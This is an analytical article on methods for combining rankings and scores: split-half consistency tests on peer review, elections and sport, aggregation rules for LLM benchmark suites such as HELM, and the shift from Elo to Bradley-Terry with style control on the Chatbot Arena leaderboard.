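Real data have no known true ranking, so experiments on them can measure only consistency. Berker and colleagues tested six ways of combining peer-review scores for proposals to use an observatory's telescopes. The data set's 136 reviewers each scored four to eight proposals, and Berker and colleagues used the 119 proposals with at least six scores. They randomly split each proposal's scores in half 1,000 times.

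| Method | Average disagreement, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.364 |
| Geometric mean | 0.369 |
| Median | 0.371 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.371 |
| Maximum | 0.409 |
| Minimum | 0.444 |

Even the best method, the arithmetic mean, isn't very consistent. Its rankings from the two halves of the scores disagree on 36% of pairs, while unrelated rankings would disagree on half. By the limit on error described above, rankings based on half the scores disagree with any correct ranking on at least 18% of pairs on average.

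The table's comparison between the methods is less clear than it looks, because the trimmed mean and the median are the same method in this test. Each proposal has six to eight scores, so each half has three or four. With so few scores, removing the highest and lowest and averaging what remains gives the median. The two methods would differ on the full set of scores.

The poor result for the maximum matters in practice because some review processes favour proposals with one enthusiastic "champion". Berker and colleagues correctly conclude that averaging would give better agreement. But a funder might favour champions because it wants the few exceptional projects that most reviewers fail to appreciate. Such a funder accepts more noise in return for a rule that better fits its goal, and a measure of consistency captures only the noise. The maximum and minimum may also produce more ties than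 the averages do if reviewers used a coarse scale, and each tie adds half a point to the disagreement.

The table's standard errors are all 0.001, which implies that results vary by about 0.03 from one split to another. With ten splits, the number used in most of the paper's other experiments, the standard error would be about 0.01. That is larger than the gaps among the first four methods, although using the same splits for every method cancels some of this variation.

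More splits can't make up for a small panel. For an average of normally distributed scores from n evaluators, the split-half estimate depends on the sample variance, whose standard error is √(2/(n − 1)) times the true variance. That error is 47% of the true variance for ten evaluators and 14% for 100, however often the organiser splits them. Comparing rules on the same evaluators removes part of the error, as does pooling many proposals, which this data set allows. With a single panel of ten people, AbC's pick could easily change if different people took part.

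### Halves are smaller than the whole

An organiser will apply the chosen rule to the full panel, but AbC tests it on half-sized panels. This matters because halving the panel worsens the performance of some rules more than others.

The clearest case comes from ALMA, a large radio telescope array whose applicants review each other's proposals. Berker and colleagues used two rounds, one with 1,635 proposals and 1,635 reviewers and the other with 1,729 of each. Each reviewer ranked ten proposals, and each proposal received ten rankings. ALMA researchers had considered *trimmed Borda*, which drops each proposal's best and worst rank before computing its Borda score. It was less consistent than ordinary Borda in both rounds, and Berker and colleagues said in their talk that trimming "significantly hurts consistency".

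Trimming would drop two of a proposal's ten rankings (20%) in actual use, but it drops two of about five (40%) in each half, so the test overstates how much trimming reduces consistency. The test also doesn't measure trimming's main benefit, which is protection against a single careless or hostile reviewer. Applicants who rank their competitors have a motive to be hostile, so trimming could be the better choice even if it is somewhat less consistent.

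Borda, the Plackett-Luce rule and an optimised scoring vector were all about equally consistent, and Kemeny was notably less so. Kemeny rankings are hard to compute, so Berker and colleagues stopped the search after 15 minutes per split and used the best ranking found. An organiser with similar equipment can expect similar results, but this isn't a fair test of the Kemeny rule itself.

The data are also too sparse for a rule that relies on pairwise comparisons. In the first round, each proposal has ten reviewers who each rank it against nine others, so it is compared with at most 90 of the other 1,634 proposals, or 5.5%. In half the data, it is compared with about half as many. Many different rankings may then fit the comparisons equally well, and a solver could return a different one for each half.

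Plurality and veto did worse than rules that use more of each ranking. If reviewers ranked at random, a proposal with five rankings would have a 59% chance of receiving no first places, so most proposals would tie at zero under plurality. An organiser with such sparse data has good reason to avoid plurality, and the consistency test gives the right result here.

### Elections and the choice of distance

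Berker and colleagues applied the test to 25 American city and county elections held under instant runoff from 2008 to 2012. Each had between 2,477 and 262,312 voters and between 4 and 25 candidates. In 21 of the elections, at least one rule showed no disagreement over ten splits, but it wasn't always the same rule. In a few, including Aspen's 2009 city council race, instant runoff was the least consistent rule.

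They had dropped ten elections where every rule showed zero disagreement, and two in Minneapolis with 379 and 477 candidates. Including those, some rule reached zero in 31 of 37 elections, and in ten of these the test gave no reason to prefer any rule. Large electorates should produce such results, because random halves of them are nearly identical. It is also less clear what a second panel would mean in an election, because the people who voted are the ones whose preferences count, not a sample drawn to estimate someone else's.

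The distance measure also matters here because it compares full rankings, which for instant runoff means the order of elimination, while the cities needed only a winner. If the halves eliminate two minor candidates in opposite orders, that counts as much as disagreeing about who should be mayor. Instant runoff's poor results therefore don't show that another group of voters would have elected someone else.

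In the 55-evaluator profile, the way consistency is measured changes which rule is picked. With the usual distance between full rankings, AbC picks Borda over plurality, because the expected disagreement is about 2.0 for Borda and 3.5 for plurality. But plurality elects A alone in both halves in 54% of splits, whereas Borda elects the same model alone in both halves in fewer than 8%, because D and E are almost tied. An organiser who measures consistency by the winner would therefore pick plurality and elect A, the model that 37 of the 55 evaluators rank last.

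The choice of distance made little difference on the ALMA data. When Berker and colleagues compared only the top 240 proposals, the number that succeeded in the first of the two rounds, the rules came out in a similar order. The organiser should still choose a distance that matches the decision, and do so before seeing the results, because the distance can determine which rule is picked.

### Races and medals

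In sport, each race can serve as an evaluator that ranks the competitors. Berker and colleagues analysed Formula One seasons between 1991 and 2018, which had about 14 races and 21 drivers on average after they removed incomplete records. The sport used three scoring systems in this period:

- from 1991 to 2002, the first six places earned 10, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points
- from 2003 to 2009, the first eight earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1
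- from 2010 to 2018, the first ten earned 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1.

Each change made the season rankings more consistent. The newer systems also did better when Berker and colleagues applied all three to every period. This is stronger evidence than comparing each system only in its own years, since several other rules also became more consistent in later seasons. The newer systems probably did better partly because fewer drivers tie on zero when more places earn points.

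The 2003 system raised second place from 60% to 80% of the value of a win, and the 2010 system lowered it to 72%. Whether these changes improved the sport is a separate question, because how much a win should be worth depends on what the championship is meant to reward. Applying a new system to old races also assumes that drivers would have raced the same way under it. Berker and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators, too, may change what they submit when the rule changes, which makes it harder to judge a proposed rule from past data.

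Their optimised scoring vector was somewhat more consistent than the official systems, but they tuned it on the same ten splits that they used to evaluate it, so it will look better on those splits than on new ones. With about seven races in each half, the difference could be large. A fairer test would choose the vector using some seasons and measure its consistency in others.

Olympic medals are the clearest example of how consistency and validity can differ. Ranking countries by total medals was much more consistent than the standard voting rules, and optimised weights rarely improved on it. An alternative is to rank countries by gold medals and use silver and bronze only to break ties. The total is steadier partly because it draws on three times as many medals, but it does this by treating a bronze as equal to a gold, and random splits cannot show whether that is right.

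### When both halves make the same mistake

The best-known experiments with separate panels took place at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and in 2021 they repeated the experiment. Berker and colleagues report that in both years the panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers, which many researchers took as a sign that decisions were arbitrary. In 2014, committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on more than three-quarters of the accepted papers, so the reviews carried only a little information.

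These experiments avoid the problem of small halves, because both committees were of normal size. They justify the complaint about arbitrariness, since a process that reverses so many of its own decisions can't be very accurate, but they don't show that a more consistent process would be better. Two committees would agree more often if both accepted every paper by a famous author, which few people would call an improvement. Agreement also has to be checked against something else. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the accepted papers' review scores with their citations and found no correlation. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but they come from outside the review process.

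If most evaluators share a bias, both halves will usually reflect it. Suppose that 240 of 400 annotators prefer response X to the better response Y because X is longer. By the normal approximation, both random halves will favour X in all but about one in 16,000 splits. No aggregation rule can correct this mistake from these preferences alone, so the problem isn't unique to AbC, but its low disagreement could give an organiser false confidence.

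A bias that only some evaluators have is easier to detect. Suppose honest scores for a proposal are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a fifth of the reviewers add five points. With many reviewers, the mean rises by one point and the median by about 0.3. The inflated scores also make the mean less consistent between halves. Its expected squared difference is almost twice the median's, so AbC would correctly choose the median. Comparing random halves is much more useful against errors that vary between evaluators than against errors they all share.

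A rule can also be consistent because it gives less weight to a minority. Suppose 60 evaluators rank x y z and 40 rank y z x. Plurality elects x by 60 first places to 40. Borda elects y by 140 points to 120, because the majority put y only one place below x, while the minority put x two places below y. The expected disagreement between halves is about 0.05 for plurality and 0.18 for Borda, so AbC picks plurality. Borda's result varies more because it gives extra weight to the minority's stronger preference for y over x, and the number of minority evaluators in each half changes from split to split. An organiser who cares about the minority has to exclude plurality before running AbC.

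Finally, the first step of the argument assumes that the evaluators are independent draws from a population, and they may not be. Suppose an organiser uses five families of AI judges, and three prefer X while two prefer Y. With one judge from each family, the expected charge for the pair is 0.69, which correctly indicates that the result is fragile. With ten identical copies of each judge, the charge falls to 0.16, and with a hundred it is close to zero, because copies of the same judge end up in both halves and agree with each other. The organiser has learned nothing new about X and Y. Assigning each family entirely to one half fixes this and brings the charge back to 0.69. The same precaution applies to benchmark tasks built from the same source material, provided the organiser knows which tasks are related.

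## Benchmark suites: combining scores from many tasks

A benchmark suite tests every model on several tasks, and its operator usually publishes one overall ranking. Each task acts as an evaluator, but it supplies scores as well as an order. The operator therefore has to decide whether the overall ranking should depend on how much one model outscores another on each task or only on which one scores higher.

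Suppose model X scores 90, 50 and 50 on three tasks, and model Y scores 60, 55 and 55. X has the higher mean, 63.3 to 56.7, because its 30-point lead on the first task outweighs its 5-point deficits on the other two. But Y wins two of the three tasks, so it ranks first under mean win rate, plurality, Borda and Kemeny.

The mean is the better guide if a point is worth the same on every task, but often it isn't. Tasks with widely spread scores have more influence on the mean, whether or not the operator thinks they matter more.

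A *normalised mean* rescales each task's scores before averaging them, and the result depends on the endpoints of the scale. One option is to give the worst model on each task 0 and the best 1. With only X and Y, the winner of each task gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so the normalised mean equals the win rate, and Y leads by 0.67 to 0.33. Adding a model Z that scores 60, 0 and 0 changes X's rescaled scores to 1, 0.91 and 0.91 but leaves Y's at 0, 1 and 1, so X leads by 0.94 to 0.67. Z beats neither model on any task, yet adding it reverses their order. Fixed endpoints, such as the score for guessing and a perfect score, avoid this problem.

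| Rule | X or Y? | Can a new model reverse two others? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | X | No |
| Mean, rescaled between fixed endpoints | Depends on the endpoints | No |
| Mean, rescaled by the observed range | Y | Yes |
| Median score | Y | No |
| Mean win rate or Borda | Y | Yes |
| Kemeny | Y | Yes, if majorities form a cycle |

The mean and the median can escape Arrow's theorem because they use more than each task's ranking.

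### Questions or tasks as evaluators

The rules disagree about X and Y only because each task counts as one evaluator. Suppose each task has 100 right-or-wrong questions, and each question is instead an evaluator that ranks the models that answered correctly above those that didn't. If c of L models answer correctly, each of them beats the L − c models that answered incorrectly and ties with the other c − 1. Counting a tie as half a win, a correct model earns L − c + (c − 1)/2 points and an incorrect one earns (L − c − 1)/2. A correct answer is therefore worth L/2 more points than an incorrect one, whatever c is.

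Every correct answer therefore earns the same number of Borda points, so Borda ranks the models by total accuracy. Pairwise majority does too, because the number of questions that only X gets right, minus the number that only Y gets right, equals X's total minus Y's total. These majorities can't form a cycle, so Copeland and Kemeny also return the accuracy ranking. X has 190 correct answers and Y has 170, so all these rules put X first, whereas they all put Y first when the three tasks are the evaluators.

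### Why HELM changed its rule

Mean win rate is a Borda count, so a third model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose three tasks rank X Y Z and two rank Y Z X. Without Z, X leads Y by three tasks to two. With Z, the mean win rates are:

- X: (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.6
- Y: (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.7
- Z: (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.2.

Y now leads, although nobody has retested X or Y. Kemeny keeps X first because X still beats each of the others on three tasks.

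HELM, a family of leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, has used both mean win rate and mean score. The original suite of November 2022 measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023, *HELM Lite*). HELM began with mean win rate because averaging numbers on such different scales makes little sense. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) replaced it with the mean score in *HELM Capabilities* because a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are on the list, and because small changes in scores can reverse ranks.

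Their leaderboard, which has 22 models and five tasks, illustrates the second reason. If a model gains one point on one task and passes five closely bunched rivals, its mean win rate rises by 4.8 points, but its mean score rises by only 0.2.

The switch was easier because all five tasks now produce scores between 0 and 1. Four report accuracy. In the fifth, WildBench, AI judges rate conversations from 1 to 10, and Xu and colleagues map 1 to 0 and 10 to 1. Adding new models doesn't change the scale because these endpoints are fixed. But the mapping makes half a point from the judges count as much as 5.6 percentage points of accuracy on another task, and nothing in the data shows that this is the right ratio.

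The new rule also made one task decisive. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, mainly because of its score in competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.674 and was the best model on two of the five tasks, so plurality would have put it first. Each task had between 448 and 1,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two such means could be up to about 0.012 if the models' errors were independent. It is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but a lead of 0.005 is weak evidence under any rule.

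This problem is common at the top of leaderboards. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) compared every pair of the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems. Of the 45 pairs, 39 had a gap that was below two percentage points or statistically indistinguishable from zero. Five pairs had a clear winner, and one depended on whether each code repository counted equally. After a correction for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner. A rule that counts only wins would treat each of these gaps as a full win.

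Stanford CRFM's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) will probably keep mean score as its aggregation rule, because the project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its documentation.

### Latent-ability models

Another approach, borrowed from educational testing, assumes that each model has a single hidden ability θ. The probability that it answers question i correctly is

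σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)),

where σ is the logistic function, bᵢ is the question's difficulty and aᵢ is its slope, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

If all the slopes are equal and every model answers every question, this method ranks models by their number of correct answers. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons gives the Borda order for the same reason.

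With unequal slopes, the ranking follows a weighted total, in which each correct answer counts aᵢ. These weights are estimated from the data. A question gets a steep slope if the models that answer it correctly also do well on the rest of the suite. In a suite with nine reasoning tasks and one safety task, the safety questions would get little weight if safety scores didn't track reasoning scores. This suits estimating a general ability, but an operator who added the safety task because it measures something different would want its questions to count for more.

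The argument for latent-ability models is stronger when scores are missing, as they often are in an index that combines many benchmarks. Suppose two tasks have slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2. A model with ability 0 would score 50% on the easy task, and a model with ability 1 would score 27% on the hard one. If these were their only scores, comparing means would rank the weaker model first. A latent-ability model can correct this if enough other models were tested on both tasks to estimate the difference in difficulty.

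### Re-ranking older leaderboards

Researchers proposed voting rules for benchmarks before HELM's change. According to Procaccia and colleagues, Pierre Colombo and co-authors suggested in 2022 that benchmarks use Borda as an approximation to Kemeny. In *VOTE’N’RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues then applied several rules to two language-understanding suites, GLUE (30 systems) and SuperGLUE (22 systems).

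The human baseline's rank changed the most. It was 15th on GLUE by mean score, but second under plurality because people had the best score on several tasks. On SuperGLUE it came first under plurality and Copeland but not under the mean or Borda, so whether machines had overtaken people there depended on the rule.

Plurality was of little use for the full ranking. It left 25 of the 30 GLUE systems tied with at least one other, because a suite with about ten tasks has few first places to distribute. Rofin and colleagues also built each leaderboard from two random systems, adding one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already on it. On GLUE this happened about 8 times per run for Borda, 5 for plurality and 3 for Copeland, and never for the mean.

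Their correlations between whole rankings are less trustworthy. For SuperGLUE, they report a Kendall correlation of 0.24 between Borda and the mean, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. But they also report that the two rules pick the same systems for the top one, top three, top five and bottom seven. That agreement alone implies a correlation of at least 0.41, so either the reported correlation or the reported agreement must be wrong.

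### The cost of rigging a suite

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* measures how many tasks a developer would need to train a model on to rank it first. It assumes that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on it and changes nothing else. Under the mean, the best strategy is to choose tasks in order of room for improvement, largest first, until the total gain covers the deficit. Under mean win rate and pairwise majority, the same task has to help against many rivals at once, so the paper uses integer programming.

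The two test cases were MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models). The table shows the number of tasks the median model needed to reach the top, and the share of models that could do so with five tasks or fewer.

| Rule | MMLU: tasks needed | MMLU: five or fewer | BIG-Bench Hard: tasks needed | BIG-Bench Hard: five or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 14% | 13 (54%) | 0.98% |
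| Median score | 23 (40%) | 9% | 12 (50%) | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 5% | 12 (50%) | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 5% | 22 (92%) | 0.49% |

Mean win rate is clearly the hardest to rig for the median model. To see why, suppose for simplicity that all m tasks rank the models identically and the target is in position r. Training on a task moves the target up r − 1 places and the leader down one, which closes the gap by r. The gap across the suite is m(r − 1), so the developer needs to train on (r − 1)/r of the tasks. That is 91% for a model in 11th place but only half for the runner-up. Pairwise majority requires half the tasks for any r, because the target needs only to match or beat each rival on half of them.

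Mean win rate therefore protects mainly against models that start far from the top, which are not the most worrying ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, fewer models could reach the top with five tasks under pairwise majority than under mean win rate. On MMLU, 5% of 22 models is a single model, which must be the one already in first place. So no challenger could win with five subjects under either rule, while two could under the mean.

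Assuming that training produces perfect scores also makes the mean look worse. Suppose a model scores 60% on all 57 subjects and the leader scores 70%. Under the mean, the developer needs to train on 15 subjects to overtake the leader if training produces perfect scores, but 29 if it raises scores only to 80%. Mean win rate is unaffected, because both 80% and 100% beat the leader's 70%.

The paper also proves that finding the minimum set of tasks is NP-hard under Borda and mean win rate. This hardness offers little protection in practice, since the paper's solver found exact answers for both suites.

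More importantly, the study keeps the list of models fixed. In the five-task example, Y's developer could overtake X by entering Z, without training Y on any task. HELM's operators limit this tactic by choosing which models to test, but the BIG-Bench Hard scores came from a public leaderboard with uploads from 718 accounts. A rule that depends on the list of models would be risky there.

### Rankings from repeated trials

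Language models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators often ask each question several times. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* tests which rankings stabilise after few attempts. Twenty models each attempted 120 problems from four maths contests, 80 times per problem. The paper applies 72 ranking methods and uses mean accuracy over all 80 attempts as its reference.

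When all the attempts were used, the choice of method mattered little. Depending on the contest, the average correlation with the reference was 0.93 to 0.95, and 19 to 34 methods matched the reference exactly. With one attempt per question, the best correlations were 0.78 to 0.86. On the four contests combined, 21 methods tied for best at 0.865, including plain accuracy and several voting rules. Part of this tie follows from the algebra above, because a single attempt is either right or wrong.

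One way to steady the ranking is to add the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. With a single attempt per question, this reduced the spread of the correlations by 16% to 52%. It improved agreement with the reference on three contests but reduced it on the hardest. On the combined set, the correlation fell from 0.865 to 0.786 because the extra answers biased the ranking away from the reference.

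The main worry about AbC is that a more self-consistent method can be further from the accuracy ranking, and this happened in the same experiments. On the combined set, Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates models with below-average Borda counts, agreed best with its own 80-attempt ranking (0.892), but its agreement with the accuracy ranking was only 0.807. Among 25 schemes that score answers by format, confidence or a second model's verdict, the more self-consistent ones also tended to be further from the accuracy ranking.

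The comparison with AbC is inexact because these tests resample attempts, while AbC splits evaluators. Also, accuracy counts as the right answer here only because the paper uses it as the reference.

### Agreement with human rankings

In another test, from *LLMs Judge Themselves*, six language models rank one another's answers and their own. The paper compares each rule's combined ranking with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's judgments. The table shows the correlations for each question, averaged over a set of general questions.

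| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Best single judge | 0.313 | 0.291 |
| Instant runoff | −0.151 | −0.237 |

Dodgson's rule ranks each item by the fewest swaps of adjacent items needed to make it a Condorcet winner. It does slightly better than Kemeny on one measure and worse on the other. The Kendall correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.35 across questions, so gaps of one or two hundredths are too small to rank the rules. Instant runoff's negative result is strange because every individual judge has a positive average. Reading the elimination order backwards could produce this result, so the result is weak evidence against the rule.

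The paper also claims that Kemeny matches human rankings better than accuracy does on every benchmark. Its own results contradict this for MMLU, where the Kendall correlation is 0.894 for accuracy and 0.733 for Kemeny. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Kemeny does much better, at 0.867 against 0.086. But this comparison changes the information as well as the rule, because the judges see whole responses while accuracy records only whether the final answer is correct. The overall "Kemeny" ranking is also partly a Borda count, because the paper applies Kemeny within each question and then averages the ranks across questions.

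Aggregation didn't always remove the judges' bias towards their own answers. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its own answers an average rank of 2.52, while the other judges gave them 2.93. Excluding self-rankings moved the model's average Kemeny rank from 2.40 to 2.71, so about three-quarters of the gap remained after aggregation. Excluding self-rankings had a much smaller effect on most of the other models.

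### Choosing which tasks count

The operator has to choose the tasks before choosing a rule, and cost often forces a small selection. Procaccia and colleagues propose two tests of whether a selection represents the full suite: the proportionality axiom and *positional representation*, which sets only a lower limit on how many selected metrics place a model at or above a given rank. With a group size of ten, a model that 23 of 100 metrics rank first must come first on at least two of the selected metrics. The requirement also covers the top two places, the top three and so on.

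Under proportionality with tolerance ε, every model's average score under any positional scoring rule, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most ε. Two models therefore keep their order if their scores on the full suite differ by more than 2ε. Procaccia and colleagues prove that (1/ε²) log(2m) metrics are always enough for m models. For the 67 models in their HELM data and a tolerance of 0.1, that comes to about 490 metrics. The full suite has only 34, so the guarantee does not help at this size.

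Searching for a good selection works better. HELM Lite kept seven of the 34 scenarios, and BIG-bench Lite kept 24 of 141 metrics. Integer programming found a smaller selection for each that met a stricter tolerance. However, Procaccia and colleagues caution that a selection based on today's models may not suit new ones, and that it reproduces any bias in the full suite. Both of their tests also consider only ranks, so a selection could pass them and still distort the mean score, which HELM now uses as its rule.

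### Running AbC on a suite

To run AbC on a suite, the operator randomly splits the tasks into two halves. The candidate rules can include mean and median scores as well as voting rules. If every model was run on every task, each half has a complete set of scores, so the method doesn't need the weights that Berker and colleagues use for partial rankings.

Five tasks can be split in only 16 ways, so the operator can calculate the expected disagreement exactly. In the example where three tasks rank X Y Z and two rank Y Z X, it is 17/16 pairs for plurality and 18/16 for Borda. AbC therefore selects plurality and puts X first, whereas Borda would put Y first. A random order would give 24/16, so neither rule is very consistent, and they differ by only one-sixteenth of a pair. HELM Capabilities also has five tasks, so one half would always contain two tasks or fewer. AbC makes more sense for MMLU,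 which has 57 subjects.

Related tasks belong in the same half, as copies of an AI judge do, but it isn't obvious which tasks are related. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that a single underlying dimension explained 95% of the variance in scores. Treating all 23 tasks as one family would leave nothing to split. It would also be a mistake, since tasks can agree simply because some models are better, and both halves should contain that information.

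Similar subject matter isn't a reliable guide either. Two pairs of tasks with nearly the same content ranked the models differently, with correlations of only 0.29 and 0.24. Berriche and colleagues attribute this mostly to scoring. Only some tasks gave partial credit, and tasks differed in whether they accepted alternative names for the same thing. It is therefore more useful to group tasks that could share an error, such as those with the same source material or scoring code.

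Grouping can also change the overall ranking. Suppose three related tasks favour X, and two unrelated tasks favour Y. If each task has one vote, X wins by three to two. If each group has equal weight, an option Rofin and colleagues offer, Y wins by two groups to one.

Comparing random halves of a suite can't reveal an error that affects the whole suite. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues examined, the software stopped each response at the first line break, which cut off one model before it had answered and lowered its score by 85.9 percentage points. Rerunning the tasks with different software is a better test. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, settings and scoring, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

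## Head-to-head leaderboards: combining votes between pairs of models

A task in a benchmark suite usually scores every model, but a visitor to a head-to-head leaderboard compares only two models at a time. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, the visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Each visitor judges one pair or a few, so nobody ranks the whole list. The operator therefore can't use plurality, veto or instant runoff, but can use win rate, Copeland, Kemeny or Bradley-Terry, which need only pairwise results.

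The votes are also spread unevenly. LMSYS, which ran the site, reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it had more than 130,000 votes on over 45 models by December 2023. Forty-five models form 990 pairs, so the average pair had about 130 votes. But GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 had 15,974 votes in total and PPLX-7B-Online had 1,041. A plain win rate would favour any model paired with weak opponents, so the operator needs a rule that adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents.

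### From Elo to Bradley-Terry

The first leaderboard, which Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published in May 2023, used the Elo system from chess. Each model has a rating R, and the system predicts that A beats B with probability

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each vote, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is A's score (1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss) and E is A's expected score. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. An unexpected win therefore moves the ratings more than an expected one. The constant K, which sets the step size, is 4 in the site's code, as reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a two-part tutorial.

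Because each update uses the current ratings, the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and each wins 50 of the 100 votes between them. If A's wins all come first, B finishes about 66 points ahead, which gives it a predicted 59% chance of winning the next vote. Reversing the order puts A ahead by the same margin. For two evenly matched models with K = 4, a vote's effect on the rating gap halves after about 60 more votes on the same pair. The second part of *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* shows a test from the site's notebook in which processing the votes in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

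Giving recent games more weight suits chess players, who improve and decline. LMSYS argued that it doesn't suit language models, because most models stay fixed after release and the operator has the full record of votes, so it doesn't need to update ratings one game at a time. LMSYS first tried tuning K, then averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orders of the votes. Averaging steadied the scores, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they still reflected the noise of individual Elo runs. In December 2023 it switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

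LMSYS found that switching from Elo to Bradley-Terry left the average ratings very similar and the order of the models almost the same, and presented the better confidence intervals as the more important gain. The theoretical case for Bradley-Terry is stronger. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that Elo scores updated one vote at a time never converge to the models' true strengths, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes does, provided that true strengths exist.

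A model may not have a single fixed strength if the company changes it without notice. LMSYS had pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies a 57% chance that the March version would beat the June one. Voters may have preferred the older version, but the mix of users could also have changed, and the older version was never compared with the models added after July. A Bradley-Terry fit adjusts for the strength of the opponents but not for a change in the voters.

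### Style control and later corrections

In August 2024, as LMSYS (2024) announced, the site offered a second ranking that adjusts for the style of the answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low compared with many users' experience. They added terms to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the left-hand model wins with probability

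σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄).

Each β is a model's strength, and each z measures a difference in style between the two answers, either in length or in the number of headers, bold passages or lists. For length, z is the difference divided by the sum, so a gap of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. The fit estimates the γs and βs together, and the site ranks models by β alone.

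GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. But if one model's answers were always twice as long as another's, votes between those two couldn't separate length from quality, and the effect of length would have to be estimated from other pairs.

With style control, the ranking estimates which model people would prefer if both answers had the same length and formatting. That is the right measure only if length and formatting distract voters from quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, in which case the adjustment would remove some real quality. Still, this kind of correction can deal with a bias that most voters share, which comparing random halves can't detect, provided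 the operator identifies the bias first.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records later changes to the method. In August 2025 the site made ordinary Bradley-Terry the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there, which implies that style control was the default elsewhere. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from chats that started with one model and became comparisons partway through. It found two new biases in these votes, towards the model on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier turns, and added a term to the fit for each. Arena also excludes some votes. In July 2025 its limit on repeated prompts was removing around 10%, and its filter for attempts to make a model reveal its name was removing under 4%.

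In July 2025, Arena also reduced the weight of votes from frequent match-ups. In the 55-evaluator example, this would stop extra comparisons between D and E from putting E first. The weighting also makes scores noisier because a few votes on a rare pair have a large effect. Arena reported wider intervals and more ties as a result.

Arena now shows a *rank spread* beside each model's rank to indicate ties. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie wholly above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals don't lie wholly below its own. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this counts too many models as tied. Suppose the intervals are 10 to 12 for A, 8 to 11 for B and 5 to 9 for C. The spreads are then 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, so A and C count as tied although A's whole interval is above C's.

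### Two electorates with the same votes

All these corrections keep the assumption that each model has one strength for all users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows what this assumption can hide, using an example in which two groups of users rank six models.

| Profile | Share of users | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | a b c d e f |
| 1 | 40% | f e d c b a |
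| 2 | 10% | a b c f d e |
| 2 | 10% | c b d f e a |
| 2 | 10% | c d a f b e |
| 2 | 10% | a e b f d c |
| 2 | 10% | b e d f a c |
| 2 | 10% | a d e f c b |
| 2 | 10% | a d e f b c |
| 2 | 10% | b c e f a d |
| 2 | 10% | b c e f d a |
| 2 | 10% | a c d f e b |

In both profiles, 60% of users prefer the alphabetically earlier model in each of the 15 pairs. Bradley-Terry therefore returns the ranking a b c d e f for both, as do Borda, Copeland and Kemeny. Any rule that uses only pairwise totals must treat the two profiles the same. But if each user tries only the top three models, everyone in Profile 2 finds their favourite, while 40% of users in Profile 1 find only the three models they like least.

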